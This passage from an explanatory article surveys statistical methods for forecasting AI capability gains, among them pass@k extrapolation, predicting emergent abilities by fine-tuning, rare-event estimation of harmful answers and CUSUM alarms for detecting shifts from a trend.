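| Emoji Movie (naming films from emojis) | Code and text | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The abstract quotes the 0.05%, which is the best of the four and partly luck. But even the worst prediction is useful, because a single run of a 40-item test would usually score zero at those last two success rates.

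Eight other tasks were less predictable. On five of them, success rates rose faster and faster with size, which the formula doesn't allow. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries. Hu and colleagues suggest that a large model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, with a faster-improving one taking over as models grow. They describe their test of this idea as superficial.

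The estimate *r*/*K* is also too high on average, because a lucky early success raises it sharply. For a true rate of 1 in 500, the average estimate is about 1 in 80 when *r* is 1, and about 1 in 250 when *r* is 2. Using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) removes the bias but requires at least two successes. Hu and colleagues say that the method doesn't yet suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides small improvements.

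Cost is a bigger obstacle for long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts at the Erdős problems cost at least $545 each, so 1,500 tries at one problem would cost over $800,000.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, reduce the number of tries needed by extrapolating. They always give the next try to the item with the fewest successes so far. Then they fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the items' success rates and use it to predict the share of items a model would solve at least once in *k* tries.

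The share of items solved at least once in *k* tries depends heavily on how much the items vary in difficulty. Suppose the average success rate is 10% per try. If all items were equally hard, ten tries would solve 65% of them and 100 tries would solve nearly all. If the items' success rates instead followed a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, the share solved would be *k*/(*k* + 9), or 53% after ten tries and 92% after 100.

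Kazdan and colleagues used 10,000 tries spread over 100 to 200 problems to predict the results of 10,000 tries at *each* problem. Their predictions were closer than those of two earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted that models would solve more than 100% of the problems. The researchers could not use the data to test predictions for success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

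Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when an ability would appear, using only models that didn't have it yet. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of one task, brings out the ability in weaker models, and more examples bring it out in weaker models still. The team used training loss to measure the models' strength. They fitted this curve:

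loss at which scores start to rise = *k*(ln *D*)<sup>*α*</sup> + *C*

Here *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the program fits *k*, *α* and *C*. Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the best checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, the first models to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much computing power as the best model needed for the prediction. The ratio was 3.9 on maths word problems, 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on a test of common sense.

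If a developer quadrupled its training compute every year, those ratios would give about 6 to 13 months of warning. But the method doesn't work consistently. On the maths problems, one prediction failed even though another based on weaker checkpoints had succeeded. The method also needs training examples, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to look for. And it predicts only the effect of more initial training, not of later training or extra computation when the model is used.

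Forecasts can reach further once models have some success. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve school maths problems. With one try or 100 tries per problem, the forecasts were reliable if the best model in the fit had used at least about a hundredth of the larger model's compute. With 10,000 tries, that model needed to have used at least about a thirtieth. More tries revealed rarer successes but did not extend the forecast.

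Baherwani and colleagues found that models of the same size can learn a skill at different points in training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted the timing for individual runs of very small models. In those models, a component that attends to the previous token forms before the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Across 30 runs, the ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the component's formation gave a median warning of 975 steps. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it detected the ability only as it appeared.

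Howe also tested the alarm on models that could never learn the skill. In one artificial language, it raised no false alarms. In another, where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, it raised a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule that also required early signs of the behaviour itself raised none. Zero in ten is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%, but the experiment is a good reason to test any alarm on cases where it should not go off.

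### Extrapolating from the likeliest cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to inputs that nobody has tried. They study harmful answers, which may not occur in 1,000 test requests but can occur among the millions that a model receives after release. For each test request, they measure the probability *p* of a harmful answer, however small. They convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

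ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of requests that reach the score *ψ*. Extending the line gives the highest *p* to expect in a larger set of requests. Suppose one request in 100 has a *p* of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. Each tenfold increase in requests cuts the exponent by a third, so the highest *p* should be about 0.2% among 10,000 requests and 1.7% among 100,000.

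Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Such errors are unsurprising for a line fitted to ten points. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, but people trying to misuse a model may deliberately send different ones.

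A correct answer to a very hard problem is also a rare event, so testers could use the same method to estimate how many of 100,000 open problems a model might solve. But measuring *p* would take much more compute. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific short text, which takes a single pass through the model. A proof can take many forms, so testers would have to sample whole attempts.

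Newer methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion by splitting the event into a chain of likelier stages. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance, but testers can estimate each stage from a few hundred samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal activity to identify unfinished answers that look likely to reach the rare outcome, then sample more continuations of those. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts related techniques from physics and chemistry.

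When a model scores close to 100%, failures are the rare events. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered around certain values. For one model on one problem, 82% involved the fraction 2/7. Their program identifies the values that tend to cause failures, tests them more often, and gives each of those results less weight to correct for the extra testing. For the same precision, random testing needed 156 times as many runs in the best case, but less than four times as many in another.

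Two models that both scored above 99.9% on one of these problems had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. The difference is 0.9 logits, or more than four months of progress at the 0.2 logits a month used in earlier examples. On an ordinary 400-item test, both would usually get full marks. The technique needs problems that a program can vary and mark, so it suits arithmetic much better than research.

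### Four statistics from the same results

Testers can also learn more from results they already have. In this invented example, a test has 200 items, and each model tries each item once. The old model has a 95% chance of solving each of the 120 easy items, a 50% chance for each of the 60 medium ones, and a 1 in 500 chance for each of the 20 hardest. Testers chose these 20 items in advance, and no model has solved any of them before. The new model has the same chances as the old one, except on five of the hardest items, where its chance is 80% each.

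| Statistic | Old model | New model | Chance of such a rise without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 72.0% | 74.0% | about 3 in 10 |
| Mean score in logits | 0.95 | 1.05 | about 3 in 10 |
| Score on the hardest tenth | 0.2% | 20.2% | under 1 in a million |
| Items solved for the first time by any model | 0.04 | 4.0 | under 1 in a million |

The first two statistics barely change. Taking logits doesn't help because it only rescales an average that has already diluted the gain. It would take ten runs of the whole test to raise the gain in the mean to about two standard errors. The last two statistics show the change in a single run, because an unchanged model would almost never solve four of those items.

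These statistics are much worse at measuring the jump's size. At a rate of 0.2 logits a month, the mean rises by half a month of progress (0.10 logits), while the score on the hardest tenth rises by two years (4.8 logits). The statistics also miss gains on other items. If the new model had instead gone from 50% to 100% on five medium items, neither of the last two statistics would have changed.

Choosing the hardest items from the old model's own results can create a false jump. In a single run, the old model fails about 56 items, including 36 easy or medium items that it misses by bad luck. If testers picked their "hardest" 20 from those 56, an identical model would score about 37% on them in its next run, up from zero. That rise is larger than the real gain in the table. Testers should pick the items using separate runs or other models.

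The number of first-time solutions also depends on how many earlier runs are on record. If five models as good as the old one each ran once, about two medium items would remain unsolved by chance, and a sixth identical model would solve one of them on average. The models being compared must also get the same number of tries, because with 1,500 tries at each of the 20 hardest items, even the old model would solve about 19. Each apparent first-time solution needs to be checked for leaked answers and grading errors, which is practical when there are only four.

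Checking many statistics produces further false alarms. With four independent statistics on each of twenty benchmarks, an unchanged model would exceed two standard errors on at least one of them 84% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, testers would have to set the threshold for each statistic at 3.2 standard errors, which an unchanged model would exceed about 0.06% of the time. In the example, two first-time solutions would just miss this threshold and three would meet it. The new model would solve at least three of the five items 94% of the time. Testers can use a lower threshold if they name one or two statistics before the release.

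### Adding up forecast errors

A single release may be only slightly better than expected, while several in a row provide strong evidence that progress has left its trend. Factories have long used a rule called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", to detect small but lasting changes in production. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. For AI models, it could work like this:

1. Before each release, forecast the new model's score from the trend in older models, and record the forecast.
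2. After testing the model, subtract the forecast from its score and divide by *σ*, the standard deviation of past forecast errors. Call the result *z<sub>n</sub>* for the *n*th release.
3. Update the running total, which starts at zero: *S<sub>n</sub>* = max(0, *S*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *z<sub>n</sub>* − *k*).
4. Raise an alarm if *S<sub>n</sub>* exceeds the threshold *h*.

The allowance *k* pulls the total down after every release, so small random errors don't build up. The total can't fall below zero, so a run of disappointing models doesn't delay a later alarm. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that setting *k* to half the shift one wants to detect gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms. An allowance of 0.5 is therefore best for a shift of one standard deviation.

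Anthropic's index allows a rough test. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend in April, and Mythos 5 was about as far ahead in June. If past forecasts were typically off by two months, each model adds about 2 to the total, and the total just passes an alarm threshold of 4 in June. If they were typically off by three months, the total reaches only 2.4 and doesn't trigger the alarm.

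The timing of the alarm also depends on which releases are counted. Including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the two on-trend models released in between, would reduce the total for June to about 3.5 and delay the alarm, even with the smaller forecast error. A developer should therefore decide beforehand whether to count every release or only those expected to advance the frontier.

The forecaster must also keep the old trend for a while. Moving the trend line up after Mythos Preview would have made Mythos 5 look ordinary, and the total would have fallen.

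Bourazas gives a version for counts, such as first-time solutions, that uses a different allowance. If testers expect 0.5 first-time solutions per release and want to detect a rise to 2, the allowance is (2 − 0.5)/(ln 2 − ln 0.5), or 1.08. One first-time solution in a release leaves the total almost unchanged, while four add 2.9.

### How often the alarm is wrong, and how late

An approximate formula gives the average number of releases between false alarms for a rule that watches only for scores above the forecast:

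(exp(2*k*(*h* + 1.166)) − 2*k*(*h* + 1.166) − 1) / (2*k*<sup>2</sup>)

The same formula gives the average time to detect a lasting shift when *k* is replaced by *k* minus the shift, in standard deviations. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, a false alarm occurs about every 338 releases. Also checking for scores below the forecast doubles the rate to about one every 168 releases. A lasting shift of one standard deviation takes about 8 releases to detect, and a shift of three takes about 2.

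For a developer that makes eight frontier releases a year, that means a false alarm every 42 years if it watches only for upward shifts, or every 21 years if it also watches for downward ones. It would need about a year to detect the smaller shift and three months to detect the larger one. This compares well with the slope-ratio test described earlier, which raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration.

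In practice, false alarms would be more common. Eight releases a year give little data for estimating *σ*. If the true forecast errors are 25% larger than the developer thinks, false alarms come every 11 years instead of every 42. Successive errors may also be correlated. If the trend line is slightly too low, for example, every new model will seem better than expected. Bourazas shows that a moderate correlation of 0.5 can shorten the average time between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. Analysts can correct for this, but they need a longer record than most AI developers have.

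CUSUM can also miss a jump in a single release. Starting from zero, an error of three standard deviations raises the total to only 2.5, and the total falls if the next models match the forecast. A simpler rule that raises an alarm at any single error of more than three standard deviations would catch many such jumps. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, compares this rule with a two-sided CUSUM with a threshold of 5. CUSUM detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after 10.4 observations on average, compared with 43.9 for the simple rule. For a shift of three standard deviations, the simple rule is slightly faster, taking 2.0 observations compared with 2.6 for CUSUM. Quality engineers often run both, and AI developers could easily do the same.

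### Choosing the threshold when errors have different costs

SAS, a statistical software company, lists three ways to set the allowance and threshold: by the average time to an alarm, by error probabilities, or by cost. Setting them by cost is most useful for AI, because a late alarm about a dangerous ability may do far more harm than a false one.

Suppose a real, lasting shift of one standard deviation occurs every two years, and measure the harm from both false alarms and late detection in months of delay. The yearly harm is then the harm from one false alarm divided by the number of years between false alarms, plus half the months needed to detect a shift. The table shows the results for a developer that has eight releases a year and watches only for upward shifts.

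| Threshold | Years between false alarms | Months to detect the shift | Yearly cost if a false alarm costs 5 months of delay | Yearly cost if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 38 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 42 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 117 | 15.5 | 7.8 | 8.2 |

A threshold of 4 is the best of these only if a false alarm is as bad as noticing a real change several years late. That would be a strange judgement if the alarm only led to a week of extra tests. OpenAI's temporary restrictions on Astra in August were also a fairly mild response. A threshold of about 2 makes more sense for responses like these. A developer could also use two thresholds, where the lower one triggers more tests and the higher one triggers a more serious step, such as delaying a release.

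An organisation that tracks many abilities needs higher thresholds. With twenty independent totals and a threshold of 4, it would get a false alarm about every two years, instead of every 42 years with a single total. It could respond to the first alarm by running a new set of tests on the same ability, since a chance result is unlikely to repeat.

Better forecasts speed up detection without adding false alarms. If a developer halves its typical forecast error, a shift of one standard deviation becomes a shift of two. With the textbook's threshold of 5, the average time to detect it falls from 10.4 releases to 4.0, or from about 16 months to 6.
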